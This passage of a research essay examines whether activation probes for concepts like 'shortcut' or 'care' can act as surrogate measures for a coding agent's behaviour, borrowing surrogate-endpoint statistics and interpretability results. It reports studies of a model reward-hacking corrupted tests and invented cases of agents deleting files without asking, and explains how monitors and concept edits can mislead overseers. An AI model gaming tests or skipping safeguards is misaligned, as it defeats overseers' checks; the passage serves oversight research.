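Patching is harder when the change is further training. The direction *v* may not represent the same concept in both versions, so someone has to check the probe on each. An agent also writes hundreds of tokens per task, and after the first token that differs, the two runs can no longer be matched token by token. The overseer would probably have to steer the new version until its scores were distributed like the old version's, which would closely approximate the mixed cell.

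Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a way to set several concepts at once in an ordinary image classifier. They train a probe on a small set of labelled pictures. When a person enters concept values for a new picture, the method searches for activations that are close to the original ones but make the probe output those values. The later layers then compute a new answer from these activations. In the paper's illustration, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and its answer changes to "grizzly bear" once someone corrects concepts such as "fierce" and "timid".

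"Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models: How to Make Black Boxes Intervenable?" defines a network's intervenability as the average fall in its prediction error when a person corrects the concept values that a probe reads from its activations, and the activations are edited to match. The paper fine-tunes networks to increase this measure. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks were more intervenable than concept bottleneck models. In the simplest version of the method, fine-tuning changes only the layers after the edit, so the output comes to depend more on the concepts while the activations and the probe's accuracy stay the same. Testing the probe would therefore not reveal the change. Intervenability measures whether correct concepts improve the answer, not what share of an effect passes through them. For example, a coding agent could rely heavily on the concept "shortcut" when deciding to cheat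 and still not write better code when someone corrects its score for that concept.

### Shares measured in control and image tasks

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma et al., 2026) measures how much each named concept contributes to a network's output. The method freezes a trained network and adds an encoder that turns its last hidden layer into one vector per concept. Each vector's length represents the degree to which the concept is present, and its direction represents the form the concept takes. A final component computes the output from these vectors alone, so the input can affect the output only through them. The effect can still pass through the wrong concept, for example if an aircraft's controls respond to the "dive" vector while the aircraft is climbing.

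They trained this system, CCW-Net, with penalties against such misrouting. Replacing the vector of an absent concept should leave the output unchanged, and the contributions of the concepts that are present should together produce the correct output. The contributions should also add up without interacting, which would remove the ambiguity between 60% and 36%, since additive contributions don't depend on the order in which they are counted.

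Rountree and colleagues measured the effects by matching similar inputs with different labels, such as "climb" and "dive", and building hybrids that combined concept vectors from both. They switched the vectors one at a time and averaged the resulting changes in output over every possible order, the same kind of averaging that gives 48% in the coding example. A concept's effect is how far its vector moves the output when another concept changes, and its share is that effect divided by the sum of all the concepts' effects.

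One task was to fly an aircraft in formation behind another, with four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Two of them apply at any moment. Another was to drive a simulated racing car, with "left", "right" and "straight" as concepts. The third was to identify 200 species of bird using 112 visual attributes. The baselines were an earlier wrapper network for the control tasks and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model for the birds. This table gives the share of the effect carried by concepts that were present:

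| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the penalties | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Racing car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Birds | not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The baselines' shares on the control tasks are what one would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all the concepts. Yet the earlier wrapper predicted climb and dive with 98.2% accuracy. When the aircraft was in lead pursuit and climbing, "climb" carried 10.6% of the effect in that wrapper and "lead pursuit" 30.5%, while "lag pursuit", which was absent, carried 41.0%. In CCW-Net, "climb" carried 32.0%, "lead pursuit" 62.8% and "lag pursuit" 4.6%. In a separate set of aircraft runs, mislabelling 10% of the training data cut the share carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, although concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

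These results are strong evidence that an accurate concept score can have little influence on the output, but weaker evidence that CCW-Net explains the original networks, because the shares describe the added parts, which were trained to behave this way. On the racing task, CCW-Net also imitated the driver much less closely than the earlier wrapper (an error of 0.0419 against 0.0015), though both cars got round the track. The bird figures come from a cruder method, in which the researchers set each attribute to "absent" and added up the changes in output. A bird lacks most of the 112 attributes, so many tiny changes could add up to a large share for absent concepts.

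### Reading and steering a coding agent

Meek and colleagues read and edited a concept in a language model that writes code, then measured the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Using an AI judge's labels, they collected sentences from earlier runs in which the model moved towards a hack and others in which it declined one. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a "hacking" direction. Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts, so taking the difference removes much of what they share because of that timing.

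Without the edit, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the originals. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less and did not significantly change the number of originals solved. Written instructions against reward hacking reduced cheating to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective over long tasks.

The most effective edit was also the hardest to interpret. The researchers optimised a vector to make honest continuations more likely and hacking ones less likely. Adding it eliminated cheating on the test problems, and the model solved 82% of the originals. A tool that translates directions into words associated the hacking direction with "trick" and "disguised", but it gave fragments such as "printStats" for the optimised vector. A developer who only wants less cheating may reasonably choose the optimised vector, but the hacking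 direction is more useful to an overseer who wants to report on the shortcut concept, because its meaning is recognisable.

Even that direction may cover more than the concept it is named after. When the model wrote short stories in which a character faced an awkward question, steering towards hacking made the characters lie more often. Steering away made them lie less often, but the effect was smaller. The edit apparently changes something like dishonesty in general, so its effect on cheating need not pass through the narrower concept of "shortcut".

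Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each claim about a network's internals needs evidence of matching causal strength. They use three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is refusal. If activations predict whether a model refuses a request, one may say that refusal is decodable. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one may say that this edit affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new kinds of attack. For the coding agent, their argument leads to something like this:

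| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Gamed tasks have higher "shortcut" scores | scores and decisions on new tasks |
| Lowering the concept makes gaming rarer | edits of the concept on many tasks |
| Most of a change's effect on gaming passes through the concept | edits of the concept, both with and without the change |
| The agent would have done this particular task honestly if the concept had been weaker | a counterfactual for a single case, which the next section discusses |

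The experiment by Meek and colleagues supports the claim in the second row for one model and mainly one kind of task. It doesn't establish the claim in the third row, because intervening on a direction can be a very effective way to change a model's decisions even if no prompt or round of training has ever worked through that direction.

Their set-up would suit a test of the third claim. The written instructions reduced cheating from 27% to 2%. A researcher could keep the instructions and raise the hacking direction back to its usual strength. If cheating returned to 17%, for example, then 15 points of the 25-point reduction, or 60%, would have passed through that direction, measured with the instructions in place. If cheating stayed at 2%, the instructions would have worked through something other than that direction, and the hacking score would be a poor surrogate for judging similar instructions.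 Lowering the direction without giving the instructions would measure the share that passes through it when the instructions are absent.

### When another part of the network compensates

An edit can leave behaviour unchanged even when the concept matters, because another part of the network takes over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (components that move information between words) help the model to continue with "Mary". The model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one is 2.57 on its internal scale. Removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each head separately does in total.

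An overseer who ablated "shortcut" and found no change in gaming might therefore wrongly conclude that the concept was not on the causal path. Gong and colleagues look for backups by remeasuring each head's importance after removing the main heads. This method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found that compensation in a vision model depends on what the removed part computed, not on the size of the disturbance. An overseer should compare any edit of "shortcut" with an equally large edit in an unrelated direction, to separate the concept's effect from that of disturbing the network.

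Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that apparent repair after a component is removed often comes from opposition that was already present. They asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Many later neurons pushed constantly in the opposite direction, and this opposition weakened roughly in proportion as the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal. Removing a component also removes the opposition to it, so the behaviour changes less than expected.

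Both accounts may be partly right. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing the main heads completely made some backup heads in a Pythia model more active, but cutting only the direct connection from the main heads did not. Other heads, which suppress copying, did respond when the direct connection was cut, as a constant opposing force would.

A constant opposing force also acts in ordinary runs, so the net result of an edit gives an overseer a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary change of the same size would do. But if backups take over only after the concept is completely removed, ablation will understate how much the intact agent relies on it. Editing the concept by several amounts would help to tell these cases apart, because a backup that switches on at some point should produce a bend in the curve of effect against edit size.

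### Edits that go too far or come too late

The size of an edit is easy to misjudge. Ahmad and colleagues measure it with a dose, *λ*, based on pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 4 for the false one, so the halfway value is 5. Setting the activation to 0 is then a dose of −5, which pushes it far below its value for either statement, although many researchers would describe this edit as removing the neuron's information.

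In their experiments, the effects of later neurons followed nearly straight lines between −1 and 1, and levelled off beyond −1. An ablation outside the normal range may therefore be poor evidence of what ordinary changes do. Capping is safer in this respect because it only lowers unusually high values and leaves most tokens unchanged. Even so, it may create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself.

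An edit can also come too late in the computation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that use misleading cues, such as a watery background when identifying a bird. They ran each network on a picture with the cue and on a matched picture without it. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched picture and measured how much of the cue's effect on the answer disappeared. Replacing them in early layers removed most of the effect. By about 57 to 66% of the way through the network, in the median case, the replacement had little effect because information from the cue had spread to other locations. The best layer for a correction came before this point in 83 to 91% of cases.

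By analogy, an overseer who edits "shortcut" in a late layer might find no effect on gaming even though the concept had shaped the decision several layers earlier, so testing a range of layers is a sensible precaution. An edit can also come too late in the written reasoning. Once a coding agent has written that it will overwrite the test file, that text can guide its later steps, so weakening the concept from then on may have little effect. Meek and colleagues largely avoided this problem by applying their edits to every token of the model's reasoning.

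Running an edit at several strengths and layers, with controls, multiplies the number of tasks needed, and for rare decisions that number becomes impractically large. If an update doubles the rate of gaming from 1 task in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and 60% of the increase passes through the concept, an overseer needs about 2.5 million tasks in each of three conditions (old, new and mixed) to estimate that share to within 20 percentage points. In practice, the overseer would have to estimate the share on tasks where the agent cheats often, such as problems with corrupted tests, and assume that it is similar where cheating is rare.

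## Effects on individual cases and the surrogate paradox

The share of an effect that passes through a concept is an average over many tasks, so it can hide that training changes the score on some tasks and the decision on others. To detect this, an overseer needs to know how each task would turn out under both versions of the agent.

### Two outcomes for every case

Statisticians describe the effects of a change on individual cases with potential outcomes. Every case has two values of the surrogate, S(0) without the change and S(1) with it, and two values of the decision, T(0) and T(1). The effect of the change on a case is the difference between T(1) and T(0). In an ordinary trial, researchers learn only half of these values, because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo.

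In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin used potential outcomes to define the principal surrogate. They sorted patients into groups by the pair (S(0), S(1)). Treatment can't move anyone between groups, since the pair already covers both possibilities, so comparing T(1) with T(0) within a group measures an effect on the same people. Prentice's capture condition instead compares different patients who ended up with the same S. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, call the result a net effect, because it mixes the treatment's effect with differences between the two sets of patients.

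An invented example shows how misleading a net effect can be. Let S be a "care" concept in the coding agent's activations, and let T be a safe action, namely asking the user before deleting files. An overseer gives both versions of the agent the same 100 tasks:

- On 20 tasks, care is active in both versions, and the number of safe actions falls from 10 to 0.
- On 20 tasks, care is active only in the new version, and safe actions rise from 0 to 20.
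- On 60 tasks, care is inactive and the agent never asks, in either version.

The old version asks on 10 of the 20 tasks where care is active for it, and the new version asks on 20 of 40. Both rates are 50%, so capture holds perfectly. But training also stopped the agent from asking on 10 tasks where the score did not change.

Frangakis and Rubin's definition excludes such cases by requiring causal necessity: where the change leaves S alone, it must have no average effect on T. Gilbert and Hudgens added causal sufficiency, which means that the change does affect T wherever it moves S by more than some amount. Write *risk_z(s₁, s₀)* for the share of cases with T(z) = 1 among those with S(1) = s₁ and S(0) = s₀. The two requirements are then:

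- Necessity: *risk₁(s, s) = risk₀(s, s)* for every *s*.
- Sufficiency: for some *C* ≥ 0, *risk₁(s₁, s₀) ≠ risk₀(s₁, s₀)* whenever *|s₁ − s₀| > C*.

Gilbert and Hudgens worked on HIV vaccines, where S is an immune response and T is infection. To predict protection from antibody levels, a researcher needs to know what level is enough, and necessity alone doesn't establish that.

Few measures will meet both requirements exactly, so Gilbert and Hudgens proposed a graded version, the causal effect predictiveness surface. In its simplest form, the surface is *risk₁(s₁, s₀) − risk₀(s₁, s₀)*, the effect on T for each pair of scores. Necessity means that the surface is zero wherever *s₁ = s₀*. For a useful surrogate, the surface moves further from zero as the two scores move apart. The surface reduces to a curve when S(0) is the same for everyone, as in HIV vaccine trials, where people on placebo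 have practically no HIV-specific immune response.

For the coding agent, an overseer could plot the change in gaming against the change in the "shortcut" score. Gaming might be unchanged on tasks where the score stays the same, fall by 5 percentage points where the score falls by one unit, and fall by 12 points where it falls by two. Even if gaming instead fell by half a point where the score stayed the same, the curve would still be useful for prediction.

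A vaccine trial can't produce this curve directly, because nobody knows what immune response the placebo patients would have had to the vaccine. Gilbert and Hudgens suggest predicting that response from something measured in everyone beforehand, using the vaccinated patients to learn how the two are related. Their method assumes that the earlier measurement doesn't help predict infection once the immune response is known, which is hard to verify.

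### Running both versions on the same task

An overseer can avoid this guesswork by running the old and new versions on the same task and recording S and T each time. However, a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. The same version may game a task in one run and do it honestly in the next, so a single run doesn't measure a fixed T(0). Suppose training has no effect on some task. In both versions, the "shortcut" concept is active in half of the runs, and the agent games the task in exactly those runs. If the overseer runs each version once, the scores will differ half of the time, and whenever they differ the decisions will too. The score will appear to track the effects of training perfectly, even though training had no effect. Two runs of the old version would show the same pattern, so comparing the old version with itself is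 a good control.

The overseer could switch off the randomness by always taking the most probable token. That makes runs easier to repeat, but it can reduce a 10% chance of gaming to zero, and users don't interact with the agent in this form. Reusing the same random numbers for both versions helps only until their texts first differ.

It is better to treat a case's outcome as a probability, which an overseer can estimate by running each version many times on the same task. If both versions game a task about half of the time, 100 runs of each give a margin of error of 14 percentage points on the difference, and reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 770 runs of each. Necessity and the predictiveness curve concern averages over groups of tasks, so the overseer can use more tasks and fewer runs of each. They should then use one set of runs to sort the tasks into groups and another to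 measure gaming, because chance variation that affects both the score and the decision in the same run would otherwise look like an effect.

No number of runs can settle what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose the agent has gamed a task, and the overseer wants to know whether it would have been honest if the "shortcut" concept had been weaker. The overseer replays the task many times from the same starting point, and the agent games it in 80% of runs with the concept at full strength and in 20% with the concept weakened. At most 20 runs in 100 could therefore end in gaming at both strengths, which is a quarter of the 80 that end in gaming at full strength. The probability that the original run would have been honest with the concept weakened is therefore between 75% and 100%, and the two rates cannot narrow this range.

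The time at which S is measured also matters. Gilbert and Hudgens include only patients who are still free of disease when S is measured, and assume that the treatment has not affected which patients these are. If an overseer reads the "shortcut" score after ten steps, they have to leave out tasks that the agent has already gamed. A new version that cheats earlier will lose more tasks, so the worst cases could drop out of the comparison. With paired runs, the overseer can at least see which tasks are missing from one side.

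*Hard, harder, hardest*, a medical paper from 2014, separates two kinds of potential outcome. The first kind, which the paper uses, depends only on which treatment a patient gets. The second, which other statisticians also use, is what would happen if the surrogate were set to a chosen value. Running both versions of an agent gives outcomes of the first kind, and editing the concept by hand, as in the previous section, gives outcomes of the second. The results can disagree if, for example, an early feature of the network drives both the "shortcut" activity and gaming, and later layers ignore the activity itself. Training that weakens the early feature then lowers the score and the gaming on the same tasks, so the score works well as a principal surrogate, but editing the activity does not change the gaming. An overseer could rely on the score for training of that kind, but the editing result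 indicates that the score will fail for any change that acts on the activity alone.

### When the concept rises and safe actions fall

In *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), Chen, Geng and Jia named the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They found that this can happen with surrogates that satisfy the statistical definition, the principal definition or Lauritzen's "strong" definition, so knowing the direction of both steps is not enough to know the direction of the whole effect. Later work often uses a looser definition, in which the surrogate only has to be *associated* with a better outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) uses this definition and applies the term to the drugs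 in CAST.

Consider another 100 tasks, again with "care" as the concept and asking before deleting files as the safe action. A 1 means that the concept is active or that the agent asks:

| Tasks | Care, old → new | Asks first, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| 30 automated jobs with no user to ask | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| 10 tasks marked urgent | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 30 ordinary tasks | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 30 tasks that look harmless | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
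| Total | 40 → 60 | 40 → 30 |

Training raises the number of tasks where care is active from 40 to 60, but lowers the number where the agent asks from 40 to 30. Both versions of the agent ask only when care is active, so care is still associated with asking after training. An overseer who assumed that the new version also asks whenever care is active would expect 60 safe actions and get 30.

Causal necessity holds here because the decision stays the same on the 60 tasks where the score does. Sufficiency fails on the automated jobs, and Prentice's criterion fails because the rate of asking when care is active drops from 1.0 to 0.5. In the earlier example, capture held while necessity failed, so neither test can replace the other. But the overseer can calculate the 0.5 only by counting safe actions in the new version, and that count already shows the fall from 40 to 30.

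A summary number can miss the problem altogether. Gilbert and Hudgens propose averaging the effect on T separately over cases where S rises and cases where S stays the same, then dividing the size of the first average by the sum of both sizes. A result above a half suggests that the surrogate has some value. In this example both averages are zero, so the result is 0/0. All the harm is on the ten urgent tasks, where the score fell. Gilbert and Hudgens assume that higher responses are of interest, as with a vaccine, so their measure leaves these tasks out. The full surface includes them, with an effect of −1 for tasks whose score goes from 1 to 0.

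### Three routes to the paradox

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. One is a harmful direct effect. For example, training that rewards the coding agent for finishing every task could add a kind of gaming that the probe doesn't detect.

In the table above, training strengthens care mostly on tasks where it makes no difference, and weakens it on the tasks where the agent's decision depends on it. This mismatch doesn't require a direct effect. If the overseer restored the concept on the ten urgent tasks and the agent asked again on all of them, that would show that the whole loss had passed through the concept, but average care would still be a bad guide to average behaviour.

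The remaining route is a common cause of S and T. Suppose that half of 100 tasks are routine and half are hard:

| | Care active, old → new | Asks first if care is active | Asks first if it is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 routine tasks | 40 → 50 | 80% | 90% |
| 50 hard tasks | 10 → 20 | 20% | 30% |

On both kinds of task, active care makes the agent 10 percentage points less likely to ask, perhaps because it writes a long warning and then carries on. But care and asking are both more common on routine tasks, so the old version asks on 68% of tasks with active care and 42% of the others, which makes care look like a good sign. Training then makes care active on 70 tasks instead of 50, and safe actions fall from 55 to 53. The loss is small, but more of the same training would increase it.

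*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a medical review, gives VanderWeele's routes as three questions for anyone considering a surrogate. If the answer to each is "probably not", one can have more confidence in the surrogate. The review calls this a subjective assessment. For a network, the questions can guide experiments, although the experiments in this table are an extrapolation:

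| Question about the treatment | Experiment on the agent |
|---|---|
| Might it harm the outcome directly, without passing through the surrogate? | Make the change, hold the concept at its old strength, and see whether decisions get worse |
| Might confounding explain why the surrogate goes with the outcome? | Edit the concept on a fixed set of tasks, and compare the effect with the association |
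| Might it move the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters? | Run both versions on the same tasks, then edit the concept on the tasks where the score moved and on those where it didn't |

All of these require the overseer to observe T, so rare decisions cause the same difficulty as in the previous section.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Statisticians have also looked for conditions under which the paradox can't occur. A standard set goes back to Wang and Taylor in 2002. Let *μ₀(s)* and *μ₁(s)* be the share of tasks with a safe action at score *s* in the old and new versions. The conditions are:

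- Monotonicity: *μ₀(s)* never falls as *s* rises.
- Dominance: for any threshold, the new version is at least as likely as the old one to score above it.
- No harm at a given score: *μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s)* for every *s*.

The proof takes one line, where *E* stands for an average over tasks:

*E[T(1)] = E[μ₁(S(1))] ≥ E[μ₀(S(1))] ≥ E[μ₀(S(0))] = E[T(0)]*

The first inequality follows from the absence of harm at a given score, and the second follows from monotonicity and dominance together. Monotonicity and dominance both hold in the example with urgent tasks, but *μ₁(1)* is 0.5 and *μ₀(1)* is 1.0, so there is harm at a score of 1 and the surrogate paradox is not ruled out.

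Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation is hard to interpret. If training had left the ten urgent tasks alone, care would have risen from 40 tasks to 70 and safe actions would have stayed at 40. The rate of asking when care is active would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.57 even though nothing bad had happened.

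Their more serious objection is that researchers can check the conditions only in a finished study that measured the true outcome, when they already know whether the paradox occurred. The conditions guard against the paradox in the next study only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same. The same limit applies to an overseer who validated a "care" score on last month's update and wants to use it on this month's.

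Another set of conditions concerns individual tasks. If the change weakens the concept on no task and affects the decision only through the concept, and if strengthening the concept makes the decision worse on no task, then no decision gets worse and the number of safe actions can't fall. The overseer can check the first of these conditions from the scores alone, before seeing any decisions. In the example, paired scores show that care disappeared on ten tasks even though the average rose from 40 to 60, so the overseer can inspect those tasks first. Medical researchers can't make this comparison, because they never see the same patient's surrogate in both arms.

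Checking for exceptions may miss the decision that matters if it is rare. If the score falls on none of 1,000 tasks, it could still fall on about 0.3% of all tasks. That is thirty times the rate of dangerous behavior in an agent that behaves dangerously on 1 task in 10,000. Random sampling will also make the score fall by chance on many tasks, so the overseer needs repeated runs to tell which falls are real.

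### How far the old relation would have to shift

Since nobody can guarantee that the relation will stay the same, Hsiao and colleagues ask how much it would have to change before the treatment became harmful. They start from one earlier study, Study A, with data on both surrogate and outcome, and a new one, Study B, with data on the surrogate only. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the curves *μ₀* and *μ₁* from Study A.
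2. Generate many altered pairs of curves that stay within a chosen distance of the originals.
3. Apply each pair to the surrogate values in Study B and calculate the effect on the outcome that would follow.

The resilience probability is the share of these simulated effects that are negative. The name is confusing because a *high* value means the paradox is likely. The resilience bound is a value near the bottom of the distribution of effects, and the paradox is unlikely if the bound is above zero. The resilience set contains the curves for which the bound stays above a level the researcher chooses. The idea comes from a familiar check on observational studies, in which researchers calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to reverse their conclusion.

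A simplified version for the coding agent shows what drives the result. Suppose that in past data both versions asked first on 70% of tasks with active care and on 30% of the others. In a new comparison, training makes care active on 60% of tasks instead of 40%. If the old rates still apply, safe actions rise by 8 percentage points. Now let each of the four rates (two for each version) drift independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution:

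| Typical drift in each rate | Probability that safe actions fall | Fifth percentile of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.5% | +3.0 points |
| 5 points | 6% | −0.4 points |
| 10 points | 22% | −8.8 points |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed drift, and a single earlier study contains very little information about how large it should be.

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, therefore estimate the drift from several completed studies. They fit a flexible average curve for each arm and measure how far the curves of individual studies stray from it. In simulations with ten earlier studies of 100 patients per arm, the estimated probability of the paradox averaged 0.757 when the true probability was 0.77, and 0.082 when it was 0.078. Fitting a straight line instead raised the second average to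 0.838, so assuming the wrong shape can make a sound surrogate look dangerous. The simulated studies varied in the way the method assumes, which Hsiao and Parast acknowledge is a strong assumption about real studies.

Their test on real data is much less convincing. In trials of a drug for schizophrenia, S was the improvement on an 18-item symptom scale and T the improvement on a 30-item one. They counted each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study and held out two. One psychiatrist's patients did better on the short scale and worse on the long one, which is the paradox, and the other's did better on both. The estimated probability of the paradox was correctly higher for the first psychiatrist (0.15) than for the second (0.02), but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

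An AI developer could supply far more data, since each past update counts as a completed study if somebody measured its effects on the score and the decision. But the simulated drift is still centred on the average of past relations. If developers train the agent against the probe, the relation is likely to move in a harmful direction, and a probability calculated this way will be too low.

### Changing the concept in the input

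Each pair so far consisted of the same task under two versions of a model. A researcher can also keep the model fixed and change a concept in the input. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote each of 2,299 real reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The result was 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambiance and noise. Five people checked every edit, and five gave each text an overall rating.

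For a classifier *N* that predicts the star rating, the individual effect of a concept is the difference between its outputs on the two texts:

*N(edited review) − N(original review)*

The outputs are lists of probabilities, so random sampling is not a problem here. Abraham and colleagues then used several explanation methods to predict this difference, including adaptations of Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors and Yeh and colleagues' method, and measured the average error. As a baseline, they took another real review whose aspects matched those of the edited one and used the classifier's output on that review instead. Most of the explanation methods did no better than this baseline.

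The methods and classifiers are old, but the design remains useful because it compares a predicted effect with an actual one on the same case. An overseer could write pairs of programming tasks that differ only in whether a shortcut is available, record how the "shortcut" score changes within each pair, and check whether gaming changes with it. The edits would need as much checking as the reviews did, because a task that makes shortcuts possible may also be longer or easier, and the agent may respond to that instead.

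Sometimes an overseer has only records and can't run the model again. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, worked out when records are enough to answer a counterfactual question about a prediction. Their example is whether a classifier that rates faces as attractive would have given a smiling person the same rating without the smile. They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that match on all the observed data must also give the same answer.

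Models that work directly from the image never pass the test. One such model might respond to the smile, and another to a background factor that accompanied every smile in the data. The two models would give identical ratings to every recorded face, but removing the smile without changing the background would change only the first model's rating.

Even models that predict from named concepts can fail. Suppose a model uses gender, smiling and high cheekbones to rate whether a face is attractive, and smiling makes cheekbones look higher. How it would have rated a smiling face without the smile depends on whether the cheekbones would still have looked high, which the data don't show. Hwang and colleagues construct two cases that fit the same data, but the probability of an "attractive" rating without the smile is 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other.

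They prove that records are enough if, and only if, the model uses just the concept in question and concepts that it doesn't influence. The researcher then replaces that concept's value, keeps the rest, and recomputes the prediction. This requires a list of what the concept influences, but not a complete causal diagram. Restricting the model in this way can make it less accurate. On artificial images in which the digit influenced whether a bar appeared at the top, the most accurate classifier used digit, colour and bar, but the estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were poor. Dropping the bar made the estimates valid but the classifier less accurate. The estimates for a change of colour were valid for every classifier, because colour influenced none of the other concepts.

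A bottleneck model of the coding agent might use the concepts "shortcut" and "edits a test file", where the first often leads to the second. If someone sets "shortcut" to 0 in the records but leaves "edits a test file" at 1, the recomputed decision describes an agent that edits tests without intending to cheat. It doesn't show whether an agent less inclined to cheat would have done the task honestly. To find that out, an overseer would have to run the agent again, weaken "shortcut" before the point where it edited the test file, and let everything after that change in response.

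## Whether shifts in the concept predict shifts in behaviour across many changes

An overseer with records of many past updates can check whether gaming usually fell when an update lowered the average "shortcut" score. This is simpler than working out what would have happened on each task. Weir and Taylor trace the method, which statisticians developed for clinical trials, to a Bayesian model by Daniels and Hughes (1997) and a joint model of surrogate and outcome by Buyse and colleagues (2000). An overseer who uses it can drop P3 but relies more heavily on P4, the premise that the next change will be like past ones.

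### Each trial as one data point

In this approach, each trial is one data point, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains. Researchers plot each treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome and check how closely the points follow a line.

One trial is not enough to validate a surrogate, however well the two effects agree. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can rescale almost any variable the treatment changes so that the average effect on it matches the effect on the outcome. Suppose an update raised gaming by 1 percentage point and also made the agent's files 20 lines longer. File length divided by 20 then "predicts" the effect on gaming perfectly.

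The model has two levels. For case *j* in comparison *i*, with *Z* = 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one,

*S_ij = μ_i + α_i Z_ij + ε_ij*

*T_ij = ν_i + β_i Z_ij + η_ij*

Here *α_i* is the effect of change *i* on the score and *β_i* is its effect on the decision. The last terms are the variation between cases within an arm. Their squared correlation is the individual-level measure, *R²_indiv*, which is high if cases with unusually high scores tend to end in gaming.

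At the second level, the pairs (*α_i*, *β_i*) vary from one change to the next, with variances *d_αα* and *d_ββ* and covariance *d_αβ*. The trial-level measure is

*R²_trial = d_αβ² / (d_αα d_ββ)*

This is the share of the variation in effects on the decision that can be predicted linearly from the effects on the score. A fuller version also uses each trial's baseline, *μ_i*, as a predictor.

Buyse and colleagues' full model estimates both levels at once. Weir and Taylor call it computationally burdensome, and *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that it could not be fitted to either of two example datasets. Most researchers therefore work in two stages. They estimate *α_i* and *β_i* separately in each trial, then regress *β_i* on *α_i*, usually giving larger trials more weight.

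Here are six invented updates to the coding agent, measured on so many tasks that one can ignore the error in each number:

| Update | Change in average "shortcut" score (scale of 0 to 100) | Change in gaming (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −3 |
| B | −2 | −2 |
| C | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | −1 |
| E | +2 | +2 |
| F | +4 | +3 |

Along the best-fitting line through these points, gaming rises by 0.71 percentage points for each additional point of the score, and *R²_trial* is 0.77. With only six updates, though, the 95% confidence interval for *R²_trial* runs from about 0.05 to 0.97.

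In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical summary, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can confidently predict a benefit in the true outcome. To find it, the overseer draws a 95% prediction interval around the line and finds where the interval stops including zero. If a new update lowers the score by 4 points, the line predicts that gaming will fall by 2.9 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 7.3 to a rise of 1.6. The score would have to fall by 8.4 points, more than twice as far as in any past update, to rule out a rise. If the overseer knew the line and the scatter around it exactly, a fall of 3.5 points would be enough. The overseer could close that gap only with data from more updates, not by testing each update on more tasks.

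### When the two levels disagree

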